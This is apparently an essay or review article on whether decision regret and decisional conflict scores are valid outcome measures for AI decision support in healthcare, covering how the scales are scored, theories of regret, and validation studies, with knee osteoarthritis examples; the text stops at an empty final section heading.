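# Decision regret as an outcome measure for AI decision support in healthcare

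## Decision aids, decisional conflict and decision regret

Decision regret is distress or remorse about a past choice, tied to the thought that another choice would have been better. Researchers testing tools that help patients choose a treatment or a screening test often measure regret afterwards with the five-item Decision Regret Scale (DRS), and count a low score in the tool's favour. Many also use the 16-item Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), which measures how uncertain the patient felt around the time of choosing. Both questionnaires are older than current AI, but researchers now use them to evaluate AI software that predicts a patient's outcomes, recommends an option or discusses the choice. A low regret score could mean that the patient chose well, or only that she feels reassured.

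A woman in her sixties with osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears away the cartilage and makes the joint painful, can have the knee replaced or put surgery off and work with a physiotherapist on an exercise programme. Surgery brings more relief on average. In a trial summarised in *Surgical Versus Non-Surgical Treatments for the Knee*, researchers randomly assigned 100 patients either to a knee replacement followed by 12 weeks of non-surgical treatment or to the 12 weeks alone, and the surgical group had improved more after a year. But surgery carries risks, requires a recovery period and can't be undone. She might accept that if she badly wants to hike again, or decline if she cares for a disabled husband, and neither choice would be a mistake. The decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that the options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values.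 Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* that treatment decisions in severe hip and knee osteoarthritis are often preference-sensitive.

### What a decision aid adds to the consultation

The woman's surgeon knows the risks of the operation much better than she does. But the surgeon probably does not know how she weighs those risks against another two years of pain, and may guess wrongly. A decision aid is a leaflet, video, website or program that explains a health decision, sets out the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, which summarises a review of 209 trials with 107,698 adults, describes decision aids as a supplement to the consultation, not a replacement for it. The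 review found that consultations ran only about a minute and a half longer when patient and clinician used the aid together, and found no difference in length when patients used it beforehand.

Alberta Bone and Joint's *Patient Decision Making Tool for Knee OA* puts surgery and "other treatments" in adjacent columns. Under "other treatments", patients read that they avoid the risks of surgery, that a targeted exercise programme reduces pain by about 27%, and that losing 5 to 10% of body weight also helps people who are overweight. Under surgery, they read about pain being all or almost all gone within six months and people returning to many of their activities.

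Other aids do more than compare facts. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Conceptual Framework Underlying Ottawa Patient Decision Aids* describes a four-page layout. The first page introduces the decision and the options. The second lists the benefits and risks, their probabilities and the strength of the evidence. On the third, the patient rates how important each benefit and harm is to her from 0 to 5, adds her own reasons, and marks the option she prefers. The last page has a short knowledge test and four questions about whether she still feels uninformed, unclear, unsupported or unsure, so that she can raise anything unresolved with her clinician. Versus Arthritis' *Making decisions with my healthcare professional* ends with a form where the patient and clinician write down what they agreed and what each will do next.

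*Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis* (Wang, Stefanski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies, 44 of which described a decision aid. The aids ranged in format from a one-page printed report to a 45-minute video.

### The Decisional Conflict Scale

Decisional conflict is the uncertainty a person feels about which option to take. The standard questionnaire for it is the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), developed by Annette O'Connor of the University of Ottawa. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) sets out its items and scoring. The patient first marks her preferred option, which is not scored. She then rates 16 statements, grouped into five subscales, from 0 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree").

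| Subscale | Items | What the patient rates |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | Knowing the options, their benefits, and their risks and side effects |
| Values clarity | 3 | Being clear which benefits matter most, which risks matter most, and which of the two weighs more |
| Support | 3 | Having enough support and advice, and choosing without pressure |
| Uncertainty | 3 | Being clear about the best choice, feeling sure, finding the decision easy |
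| Effective decision | 4 | Having made an informed choice that reflects what is important, expecting to stick with it, being satisfied |

The total score is the average of the 16 answers multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). Each subscale score is calculated the same way from its own items. Higher scores are worse even on the subscales with positive names, so a patient who scores 100 on "informed" feels completely uninformed.

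Two cut-offs are in common use. O'Connor associates scores below 25 with people going ahead with their decision, and scores above 37.5 with delay or with feeling unsure about carrying it out. A patient scores 25 if she ticks "agree" for all sixteen statements, and 37.5 if she ticks "agree" for half of them and "neither agree nor disagree" for the other half. She can therefore exceed the upper cut-off without disagreeing with any statement. The manual does not label the range between the cut-offs, and researchers have interpreted the lower one differently. *Suboptimal quality of female oncofertility care*, a study of cancer survivors who had faced decisions about preserving their fertility, takes a score below 25 to mean that conflict is absent, a stronger reading than O'Connor's. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced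 decisional conflict*, count scores of 25 and above as clinically significant conflict.

All 16 items of the Decisional Conflict Scale measure patients' perceptions, including whether they believe they know the benefits of each option. A patient who has misread the figures and thinks a knee replacement never fails can therefore still score 0, the best possible score, on the informed subscale. Detecting her mistake requires a separate knowledge test.

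### The Decision Regret Scale

The DRS asks about a past decision. Brehaut and colleagues, who published its validation in 2003, define what it measures as "distress or remorse after a [healthcare] decision" (quoted in Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale*). On the form, which O'Connor (1996) published as *Decision Regret Scale*, the patient thinks back to a decision she made after talking to a doctor or other health professional and circles a number from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree") for each of five statements.

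Three statements are favourable to the choice and two, the second and the fourth, are unfavourable. The mixture guards against acquiescence bias, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire asserts, as *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* explains. Before scoring, the researcher reverses items 2 and 4 by subtracting the answer from 6, so that a high number means regret on every item. The score is then

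DRS = (mean of the five items − 1) × 25,

which runs from 0 (no regret) to 100 (high regret) in steps of 5.

Suppose the woman had her knee replaced and fills in the form six months later.

| Item | Her answer | Number circled | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "It was the right decision" | Agree | 2 | 2 |
| 2. "I regret the choice that was made" | Disagree | 4 | 2 |
| 3. She would make the same choice again | Agree | 2 | 2 |
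| 4. "The choice did me a lot of harm" | Neither agree nor disagree | 3 | 3 |
| 5. "The decision was a wise one" | Agree | 2 | 2 |

The five numbers in the last column add up to 11 and average 2.2. Subtracting 1 from the average and multiplying by 25 gives a score of 30.

That is a surprisingly high score for someone who thinks her decision was right and wise and would make it again. Becerra-Perez and colleagues class 0 as no regret, 5 to 25 as mild regret, and 30 or more as "moderate to strong regret", which puts her in the top band. They knew that one neutral or unfavourable answer among four plain "agree" answers is enough to reach 30, and considered this a sensible cutoff, but the label still seems too strong for her answers. The "mild regret" label has a similar problem, because a patient who gives the mildly favourable answer to all five items scores 25, and only one who gives the most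 favourable answer every time scores 0. Part of the difference between "no regret" and "mild regret" may be how willing people are to choose extreme answers.

The DRS has no agreed cut-off. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, reports that researchers commonly read any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as important regret. Because scores move in steps of 5, "above 25" and "30 or more" are the same threshold. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, attribute that threshold to the scale's developers, whereas Becerra-Perez and colleagues found no guidance on which scores are clinically significant.

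Item 4 differs in kind from the others because it is about whether the choice did harm, which is an outcome. Suppose two women read the same decision aid, weigh the same considerations and have the same operation, but one gets an infection in the joint. If both give the mildly favourable answer to the other four items, the woman who strongly disagrees that the choice harmed her scores 20 and the woman who strongly agrees scores 40, even though they decided equally well. In practice, the infection would probably change the infected woman's other answers too.

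The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of research measures, gives scoring instructions that omit the reversal of items 2 and 4 and add up the converted items instead of averaging them. By those instructions, the woman in the example scores 200 on a scale that has a maximum of 100. The same entry usefully recommends giving the questionnaire after a discrete decision, when the patient can reflect on its effects. It describes the DRS as a poor fit for something ongoing, such as a treatment plan.

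### Why trials measure both

Pairing the two scales reflects the Ottawa Decision Support Framework, a theory that O'Connor and her colleagues published in 1998 and have revised several times. It covers what patients need in order to decide, the support that can meet those needs, and the outcomes that should follow. A patient facing a difficult choice may lack knowledge, hold unrealistic expectations, be unclear about what matters to her, or have too little support. Some of her uncertainty comes from the choice itself, since either option means giving something up. Unmet needs add to that uncertainty, and a decision aid can remove only what they add.

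The theory also links decisional conflict to regret. In the version O'Connor (2006) set out in *Ottawa Decision Support Framework to Address Decisional Conflict*, patients' needs affect the quality of their decision, which in turn affects their actions, health, use of services, and emotions such as regret and blame. On this account, the woman who never understood how long recovery takes feels torn, chooses surgery anyway, and months later blames herself or her surgeon. If the theory is right, a good aid should lower her DCS score soon after she uses it and her DRS score later. The *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide Form for Two*, written for patients, warns people who answer "no" to any of its four screening questions that they are more likely to delay, change their mind, feel regret or blame others.

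Some evidence links decisional conflict to regret. O'Connor's DCS manual cites a meta-analysis by Sun in which people were five times more likely to express regret for every unit increase in the DCS. The unit is presumably one point on the older 1-to-5 version, equal to 25 points out of 100. Becerra-Perez and colleagues measured conflict in 258 Canadian primary care patients right after a consultation and regret by telephone two weeks later. Of those with a DCS score of 25 or more, 22% had a regret score of 30 or more, compared with 9% of the rest.

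These associations do not show that lowering conflict lowers regret. Gonçalves (2021), in *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, points out that having several options can contribute both to conflict before a decision and to "if only" thoughts afterwards. If a hard decision causes both, an aid that reduced conflict might not reduce regret. *20th Anniversary Ottawa Decision Support Framework* (2020), an overview of four systematic reviews, also found that average DCS scores start high and decline shortly after people decide, even if they receive no information. A fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that an aid works unless the score fell less in a comparison group.

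The framework's developers have since given both measures a smaller role. In Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *The Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF)* (2020), the primary outcome is the quality of the decision, meaning that the patient was informed and her choice matches the features she values most. The total DCS score is now optional, mainly for comparison with earlier trials, although three of its subscales remain as measures of the decision process. Regret is also optional, for decisions with a high likelihood of it, and the developers describe the timing of its measurement as controversial. The balance is similar in research on the knee decision, where 15 of the 69 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed used an instrument for decision quality, 13 used the DCS and five used the DRS.

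### Three kinds of AI decision support

AI decision support is software that uses machine learning to predict a patient's outcomes, recommend an option or discuss the choice. What the patient sees depends on which of these the software does.

A printed aid can describe how patients generally fare after a knee replacement, while a predictive model uses a particular patient's symptoms and clinical data to estimate how that patient would fare. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* describes a randomised trial of a predictive aid, with both the DCS and the DRS among its outcomes. The AI group received educational material, an exercise on their preferences and personal predictions, while the control group received only the educational material, so any difference between the groups could not be attributed to the predictions alone.

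Recommendation goes a step further and names an option. The underlying method is older than machine learning. The developer lists the possible outcomes of each option with their probabilities, asks the patient how much she values each outcome, multiplies and adds, and recommends the option with the highest total, its expected utility. With invented numbers, suppose surgery has an 80% chance of a good result, which she values at 90 out of 100, and a 20% chance of a poor one, which she values at 30. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. If exercise comes to 65, the program recommends surgery. If she dreads the operation and would put the same two results at 70 and 0, surgery falls to 56 and the recommendation flips. An error about her values can do as much damage here as an error about her knee. The Ottawa group's aids deliberately stop short of recommending, on the grounds that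 people do not choose by maximising expected utility and that formal measurement of their values is complex and error-prone. (In machine learning, "regret" means the shortfall in reward between what an algorithm chose and the best it could have chosen, which is a different thing from a patient's regret.)

Conversation means that the patient asks a chatbot questions in her own words and gets answers in fluent prose. One chatbot can explain, predict and recommend within a few minutes, so these categories describe what the software is doing at a given moment more than separate products. The older questionnaires may also miss a chatbot's influence. The DCS includes an item on whether the patient is choosing "without pressure from others", and the Ottawa framework's examples of sources of such pressure are spouses, family, health professionals and society. A patient whom a chatbot has persuaded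 to have surgery might not think of it as one of the "others", and could truthfully report no pressure.

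## Theory: what regret responds to and whether it shows a bad decision

Researchers who measure regret usually want to know how well patients decided. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* describes regret as a valuable proxy for the quality of the decision-making process. Whether regret is a good proxy depends on what causes it.

Ruth has osteoarthritis of the knee. She reads a decision aid carefully, understands that some replaced joints become infected, and decides the chance of hiking again is worth that risk. Her new joint becomes infected, and a year later she walks worse than before the operation. Carol has the same disease and cares for a disabled husband. She believes that knee replacements never fail, and she agrees to surgery without realising that she won't be able to lift him for weeks. Had she known, she would have chosen the exercise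 programme. Her daughter happens to be between jobs and comes to stay, the operation goes perfectly, and Carol is delighted.

Decision quality does not depend on how things turned out. Ruth decided well and Carol decided badly, so a measure of decision quality should put Ruth ahead. People often rank such decisions in the opposite order. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* (Shepherd, 2022), a paper on decisions made for people who cannot consent themselves, describes two biases that can cause this. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result. Hindsight bias means overestimating, once the result is known, how likely it was beforehand. Both can affect Ruth's answers because she fills in the DRS after her infection.

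### Regret as a comparison with the other option

Regret theory comes from economics. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published one version in 1982, and David Bell published another in the same year. They wanted to explain why people's choices under uncertainty depart from expected utility, and they proposed that people also care about what they would have got from the option they turned down. In a simple form, the felt value of choosing A over B is

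felt value of A = u(A) + R(u(A) − u(B)),

where u is how good each result is in itself. The function R is zero when both options would have turned out equally well. It is negative when B would have turned out better, which is regret. When B would have turned out worse, R is zero or positive, and Loomes and Sugden call the positive feeling rejoicing. A person who foresees all this picks the option with the highest average felt value.

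In the earlier knee example, the invented figures gave surgery an 80% chance of a result worth 90 and a 20% chance of one worth 30. If exercise reliably gives a result worth 70, surgery has the higher expected utility before regret is included, at 78 against 70. To keep the sums short, we ignore rejoicing and assume that regret grows faster than the gap between the result a patient gets and the better one they missed, so that missing out on 20 points subtracts 15 and missing out on 40 points subtracts 60.

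| What the patient does | If surgery would go well (80%) | If surgery would go badly (20%) | Average felt value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has surgery | 90 | 30 − 60 = −30 | 66 |
| Exercises, and learns how surgery would have gone | 70 − 15 = 55 | 70 | 58 |
| Exercises, and never learns | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If she will learn how the other treatment would have turned out, whichever she chooses, regret lowers each option's average score by 12 points and surgery still scores 8 points higher. But a patient who chooses exercise never learns how her knee would have been after surgery. In this simplified version she then feels no regret, so exercise scores higher, 70 to 66, although neither treatment has changed.

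Patients rarely learn how the other option would have gone. *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment* (Selby, Aquina and Pawlik, 2020) discusses a fictional 60-year-old with early breast cancer who has her breast removed to avoid radiotherapy, after several careful conversations with her surgeon. The cancer has not spread. She then reads that the smaller operation followed by radiotherapy gives the same chance of survival, and wishes she had chosen it. Selby and colleagues point out that she does not know what her life would have been like with the other treatment. She is comparing a disfigurement she lives with every day to five or six weeks of radiotherapy she never had.

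So her regret depends on an alternative she has to imagine, and she may imagine it too favourably. According to Gonçalves, people tend to dwell on how the past could have been better rather than worse. A patient who had the smaller operation and found the radiotherapy exhausting could just as easily regret not having had the larger one.

Regret also differs from disappointment. Howard explains in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* that disappointment comes from comparing a result with what the person expected or hoped for from the same option, whereas regret comes from comparing it with another option. Ruth could be very disappointed with her knee without wishing she had chosen exercise. The DRS item about whether the choice did harm would probably still pick up her disappointment.

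Regret theory predicts that Ruth will feel regret and Carol won't. The formula doesn't include how well informed they were or whether surgery suited their lives. If the theory were complete, a regret score would be a rough measure of outcomes, distorted by what patients can learn or imagine about the alternative.

### Regret as self-blame

In 2002, Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg proposed a different account, decision justification theory, which divides regret into two components. One comes from a result that compares poorly with some alternative, much as in regret theory. The other is self-blame, the feeling of having made an unjustified choice.

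Either component can occur without the other. Howard describes a parent who bets his child's modest college fund at a casino and quadruples it. The parent may still reproach himself for the bet, despite the excellent result. Howard calls this feeling remorse, because the parent wronged the child, and thinks regret would be out of place. On Connolly and Zeelenberg's account, it could count as regret of the self-blaming kind. Ruth, by contrast, had a poor result, but she can remember weighing the risk of infection and accepting it, so she has less to blame herself for.

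This means the quality of a decision can affect regret, but only through what the patient believes about it. Carol could blame herself if she realised how little she had understood, but after a successful operation she has no reason to check.

Self-blame also depends on who made the choice. Selby and colleagues cite two studies in which men with prostate cancer who were less involved in the decision regretted it less. According to *Facilitating patient centred decisions about serious illness care*, parents seem to suffer much more distress and grief when they feel responsible for withdrawing life support from a terminally ill child than when physicians make the same choice. The prostate cancer finding is only an association, and the less involved men may have differed in other ways; for example, some may have had an obvious best treatment. But if responsibility increases self-blame, a hospital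 could lower its regret scores by no longer asking patients what they want.

A recommendation can have a similar effect. The patient still makes the choice, but she can justify it by saying that she followed expert advice. She can say this whether the advice was to have surgery or to exercise, so either recommendation can reduce self-blame.

An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose that option X leads to a poor result for 20% of patients and option Y for 30%, and that they are otherwise alike. A good result causes no regret. A poor result causes 20 points of regret, plus another 30 from self-blame if the patient chose alone, or 5 if she followed a recommendation.

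| Group | Poor results | Regret after a poor result | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose X without advice | 20% | 20 + 30 = 50 | 10 |
| Followed advice to choose X | 20% | 20 + 5 = 25 | 5 |
| Followed advice to choose Y | 30% | 20 + 5 = 25 | 7.5 |

The patients who followed the worse recommendation have poor results more often than those who chose alone, but they feel less regret. Judged by regret alone, the bad advice would seem to have helped them. Regret still distinguishes good advice from bad in this example, but trials usually compare advice with no advice.

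The prediction holds only if the patient follows the recommendation and thinks it was reasonable to trust its source. She might not think that about software, and after a bad result she could blame herself for listening to a chatbot at all, whereas few people would blame themselves for listening to a surgeon. The same reasoning implies that a patient who rejects a recommendation and then does badly will blame herself more than if she had received no advice. Experiments have examined how people assign blame after following or rejecting AI advice.

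### Coming to favour the chosen option

People also revise their opinions to suit what they have done, which psychologists call post-decision rationalisation. In an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the appliances again. On average, they rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower.

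Something similar probably happens after medical decisions. Howard writes that people have psychological mechanisms that counteract self-blame and regret, and that they adapt very well to their circumstances. They also tend to expect more regret than they later feel. A year after her operation, Carol may sincerely remember having wanted to hike again more than anything, and call her decision wise. Her low regret score would then reflect a preference she formed after the surgery rather than one that guided her decision.

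Howard suggests that if people work to suppress regret, the regret they still express may be better evidence than their satisfaction. Howard presents this as a possibility that psychologists have not explored much. If it is right, a high regret score would deserve more attention than a low one, and very little regret in both groups of a trial would be weaker evidence than it seems. But even persistent regret may be evidence about the result more than about the decision. Ruth has good reason to keep wishing she had not had the operation, because adapting will not give her a working knee.

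Conversational software could make rationalisation easier. A patient who has already settled on surgery can ask a chatbot why surgery suits her and get several good reasons within seconds. If those reasons are true and new to her, she is better informed. If they only restate her choice more persuasively, she gains reassurance, meaning more comfort or confidence without more knowledge or a choice that better fits her values. Her DRS score could fall by the same amount in either case.

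### Regret after a justified decision

These theories describe when people feel regret, but philosophers have also asked when people should feel it. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, argues that a person should not regret a past decision that was justified at the time. In a later book, McQueen (2024) argues that many of our regrets are unwarranted. On this view, Ruth can wish her joint had never become infected, but she has no reason to regret deciding to have it replaced. Carol's decision was unjustified when she made it, and her good luck doesn't justify it.

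Howard disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who holds that regret is appropriate only when a person has made a mistake, since its function is to make us act differently next time. Suppose a man has a lottery ticket with a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars, and sells it for $20. Its expected value was only $10, so selling was a good decision, but the ticket wins. Howard thinks the man's regret is entirely appropriate, because he had a real choice and the other option would have turned out far better.

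The disagreement matters less for measurement than for philosophy, because neither McQueen nor Howard would say that Ruth's regret shows she decided badly. McQueen would tell her that the regret is unwarranted, and Howard would tell her that it makes sense.

Some treatments make the problem harder by changing what patients care about. Howard discusses research by Miles Little and colleagues on patients with recurrent lymphoma who had very strong chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own stem cells. Beforehand, many saw death as the only alternative and felt they had no choice. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not consent to it again. Most had probably had chemotherapy before, and thought they knew what to expect. Little's group concluded that no explanation, however careful, could have conveyed what the treatment would be like.

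If nobody could have given these patients the missing information, it is hard to call their regret a sign that the decision process failed. The regret is still useful evidence about what the treatment is like to live through, which the next patient would want to know. But it is weak evidence about how carefully the patients or their doctors made the decision.

Regret sometimes reveals a bad process. Selby and colleagues distinguish regret about the outcome, regret about the option, and regret about the process, such as having felt rushed, poorly informed or left out. The breast cancer patient in their case mostly regrets the option. But she also says maybe she didn't need the more disfiguring surgery, which could mean she never fully understood what it would do to her appearance. To find out, her surgeon would have to review what she was told and what she understood. The DRS covers whether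 the decision was right and wise, but not whether she felt rushed or knew what to expect, so her score would not show whether she had understood.

### No regret after a poor decision

McQueen's argument explains why a high score need not indicate a bad decision. An example from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, which Blumenthal-Barby describes in *The Impossibility of Regret*, gives a reason to distrust low scores too. A teenage girl becomes pregnant and has the child. As an adult, she can see that the decision was not justified in her circumstances. But she loves the child, who would not exist if she had decided otherwise, and according to Wallace this makes it impossible for her to regret the decision. She can believe both that it was wrong and that she would make it again.

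Wallace calls the first attitude "affirmation" and distinguishes it from a judgement about whether the decision was justified. Blumenthal-Barby infers that, in research measuring decision regret, someone who reports no regret may still think the decision was wrong, and that asking about regret may be futile when the decision has created a strong attachment.

The DRS measures both attitudes and averages them. Its third item, about making the same choice again, is very close to Wallace's description of affirmation. The first and fifth items are judgements of whether the decision was right and wise. If the mother gives the most favourable answer to the items on regret, repeating the choice and harm, but disagrees that the decision was right or wise, her five numbers after reversal are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 4. Her score is then 30. The woman in the earlier worked example also scored 30, but she thought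 her decision was both right and wise. The average hides this difference, which the separate answers would show.

It is unclear how much of medicine this argument covers, since few people become as attached to a knee replacement as to a child. The argument is strongest for decisions about pregnancy and fertility, and for disability, which Wallace discusses at some length. A deaf person whose work and friendships depend on being deaf may be unable to regret it, and Wallace holds that this does not commit anyone to thinking deafness better for a child who could hear. Weaker attachments may have a similar but weaker effect. If Carol joins a hiking club and makes her closest friends there, she will find it hard to wish she had never had the operation, even if she learns what she had misunderstood.

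### Choosing with regret in mind

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly. It might be a good reason to choose differently, even if later regret is a poor guide to how well someone decided.

In *The role of regret in informed consent*, Little (2009) argues that discussions of consent have paid too little attention to regret theory. People who consent to treatment tend to decide intuitively, and they give more weight to the size of a possible consequence than to its probability. They also avoid decisions they may regret. Little suggests that clinicians discuss regret along with the options and their risks.

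Howard defends a limited version of this idea. Sometimes other people's regret is only evidence of an ordinary fact. If 80% of the buyers of a certain car regret buying it, the car probably has a defect, and a buyer who learns what the defect is no longer needs the regret figure. The stem cell transplant is different because a patient cannot learn in advance what the suffering is like. Hearing that others regretted the treatment can still make her realise that she may be underestimating the suffering and that her priorities may change. She might go ahead anyway, but she would know more about the limits of what she can foresee.

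Anticipated regret can also mislead. Howard describes research in which parents reluctant to vaccinate their children predicted more regret if a vaccine harmed the child than if the child suffered similar harm from going unvaccinated. Such predictions can lead a parent to accept a larger risk to avoid the more painful regret. Howard thinks comparing predicted regrets cannot justify the choice, partly because parents can't foresee what either experience would be like. A patient who expects to regret one option also needs to consider the other, because she may well regret that too.

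*First ensure no regret* (Ghinea, 2025) proposes that consent should aim to minimise regret. The argument starts from the decision-theory principle that information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Since gathering and explaining information takes time, clinicians have to choose what to discuss. Ghinea argues that the most valuable information is about the possible futures a patient may regret, not about which treatment is best.

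This would have helped Carol. If a surgeon had asked what could make her regret the operation, she might have mentioned her husband, and the surgeon could then have explained how long she would be unable to lift him. The same question would have changed little for Ruth, who had already considered infection and accepted the risk. Her later regret would not show that the conversation had failed, so even a consent process designed around regret needs another test of whether it worked.

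Warnings about regret could steer people, meaning change what they choose through wording, order or recommendation rather than through better information or clearer values. Howard gives the example of anti-abortion campaigners who warn that many women come to regret abortions, a claim Howard says the evidence has not borne out. Software that mentions regret for only one option could push patients in the same way without stating anything false. One trial included regret rates in a decision aid, which makes their effect on choices measurable.

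### Whether regret harms the patient

A trial might measure regret because it is unpleasant, whether or not it shows that the decision was bad. Selby and colleagues note that regret about an option or a process can come with self-criticism, anxiety and depression. In the Canadian chronic pain survey, regret was associated with poorer physical and psychological health.

*Will I Regret This?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, disputes the importance of regret for wellbeing. It concludes that regret is not itself harmful, does not reliably indicate that harm has occurred and does not prevent benefit. In one of its examples, some physicians refuse to sterilise younger women who ask for it because the women may regret it later. If the argument is right, regret matters much less than those physicians suppose.

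Its second claim is the most relevant to the DRS and the most persuasive. The breast cancer patient's treatment succeeded, and she might have regretted the alternative more. Ruth's regret does accompany a real harm, but her surgeon can detect an infection without a regret questionnaire. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions*, a systematic review of 59 studies, lists adverse physical health outcomes among the factors most often associated with regret. So regret and harm are somewhat correlated across groups of patients, even if one patient's regret is an unreliable sign of harm.

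The claim that regret is not itself harmful is harder to accept. The studies linking regret to anxiety and poor health can't show whether it causes these problems or results from them, since people who are ill or anxious have more reason to regret their decisions. But regret is painful, and some patients feel it for a long time. It seems reasonable for a trial to count relief from regret as a benefit, as long as the researchers don't present it as evidence that patients made better decisions.

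### Whether decisional conflict should fall

A similar dispute over decisional conflict started earlier. In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) called the goal of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and proposed that decision aids drop it. They also questioned the values clarification exercises in many aids and wanted more research before anyone endorsed their routine use.

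One reason to doubt the goal is that conflict may help people decide well. Shepherd describes the view that conflict encourages people to deliberate and engage with the decision, and that feeling torn is a normal response to a complex choice under uncertainty. Ruth may have felt torn for weeks because she took the risk of infection seriously. Carol thought surgery could not fail, so she had no reason to feel torn. Carol would probably have had a better DCS score than Ruth on the day each agreed to surgery.

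Selby and colleagues cite a 2017 editorial by the biostatistician Andrew Vickers, *Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making*, for the point that an absence of regret does not necessarily mean that shared decision-making succeeded. Shepherd reports a related worry that low regret may rest on a false hope, which is the opposite of an informed decision. Carol's low regret rested on a false hope, although what she hoped for did happen.

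Defenders of the goal reply that unresolved conflict is harmful. It can cause distress and physical tension, as well as the delay and blame that the Ottawa group warns patients about. Shepherd also notes that expressions of uncertainty generally appear to lead to inaction. How much a delay matters depends on the disease. A woman with knee osteoarthritis can usually take another three months to decide without losing the option of surgery, but a patient with a fast-growing tumour may not be able to wait that long.

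The reply also relies on the link between conflict and later regret, but part of that link may arise because both questionnaires pick up patients' doubts about their choice. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, a study of cancer patients with devices for long-term access to a vein, found that patients with more conflict were more likely to have moderate or high regret. But the researchers gave both questionnaires after the device was in place. They warn that conflict remaining after a decision may overlap with regret, particularly on the uncertainty and effective-decision subscales, and recommend measuring conflict before the decision and regret later.

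They also recommend routinely assessing conflict before patients decide, and most of the criticism of the DCS doesn't apply to this use. A clinician can use a high score to identify a patient who needs something explained. But some conflict comes from the choice itself, as the Ottawa framework recognises, and support could remove it only by playing down something the patient cares about. Counting every fall in conflict as a success would reward that kind of support too.

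McCaffery, Irwig and Bossuyt (2007), in *Patient Decision Aids to Support Clinical Decision Making*, proposed judging decision aids by other outcomes, mainly long-term health and quality of life. They argued that researchers had concentrated on the decision process and knew relatively little about whether patients who used aids ended up healthier than patients whose clinicians led the decision. In their proposed trial, researchers would randomly assign patients to treatment A, treatment B, a choice between them with a clinician's support, or the same choice with a decision aid.

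Comparing average outcomes across large groups is less vulnerable to luck than judging one patient's decision by its result. We can't tell from Ruth's infection whether she decided well, but if patients who used an aid did worse on average than patients who decided with a clinician, that would be a reason to doubt the aid. The comparison can still miss the benefits of a good decision, because a carer who sensibly declines surgery may end up with a worse knee, and a quality-of-life questionnaire might not measure what she gained.

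Random assignment protects a comparison of regret scores against luck, because unlucky patients should be about equally common in each group. It doesn't protect against changes in self-blame or rationalisation, because the decision support itself can cause them. Suppose one group gets a confident recommendation from an AI system and the other gets a leaflet. Lower regret in the first group could mean that more patients received an option that suited them. It could also mean that the same number did, but the rest blamed the AI system instead of themselves.

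## Validation and follow-up studies: what a regret score records

The theories suggest that a patient's regret depends on how her treatment turned out, what she imagines about the alternative and how much she blames herself. Researchers have compared scores on the DRS and similar scales with other information about the same people, which gives some idea of how much each factor matters in practice.

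### The 2003 validation

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, developed the DRS because they could not find a validated, reliable way to measure regret after health care decisions. They gave the scale's five items to four groups of patients who had made different decisions, then checked whether patients' answers to the items were consistent with each other and whether the total score was related to other measures as a regret score should be.

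Agreement between the items was good. The usual statistic for it is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as patients answer the items more consistently. In its simplest form, for five items,

alpha = 5r / (1 + 4r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Alpha was between 0.81 and 0.92 across the groups, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 to 0.70. So a patient who calls her decision wise will usually also say that she would make it again. This is a good reason to combine the items into one score, but it doesn't tell us what the score measures. Five questions about how much she likes her surgeon might be just as consistent.

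The comparisons with other measures are more informative. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation that two scores share.

| Compared with the DRS | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | −0.40 to −0.60 | 16% to 36% |
| Decisional conflict | 0.31 to 0.52 | 10% to 27% |
| Overall quality of life | −0.25 to −0.27 | 6% to 7% |

Brehaut and colleagues describe all three correlations as strong, which seems generous for quality of life. The correlations are in the expected directions, and groups of patients who felt differently about a decision also had different regret scores. The correlations are also low enough to suggest that the DRS measures more than satisfaction.

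However, all three comparisons are with patients' own ratings. Some people answer almost any question about their health care more negatively than others do, which would produce correlations like these even if the questionnaires had little else in common. None of the three measures tests what patients knew or whether the option they chose suited them. The validation therefore supports using the DRS to measure how patients feel about a past decision, but it doesn't show that patients with low scores decided well. Carol would fit the pattern because she was satisfied and felt no conflict or regret, even though she wrongly believed that knee replacements never fail.

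*Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* found that patients with more regret had lower quality of life and more symptoms of depression, but it called this part of the validation "barely satisfactory" because the correlations were weak. It suggested that personality, socioeconomic status and health might strongly affect regret.

### What the questions leave out

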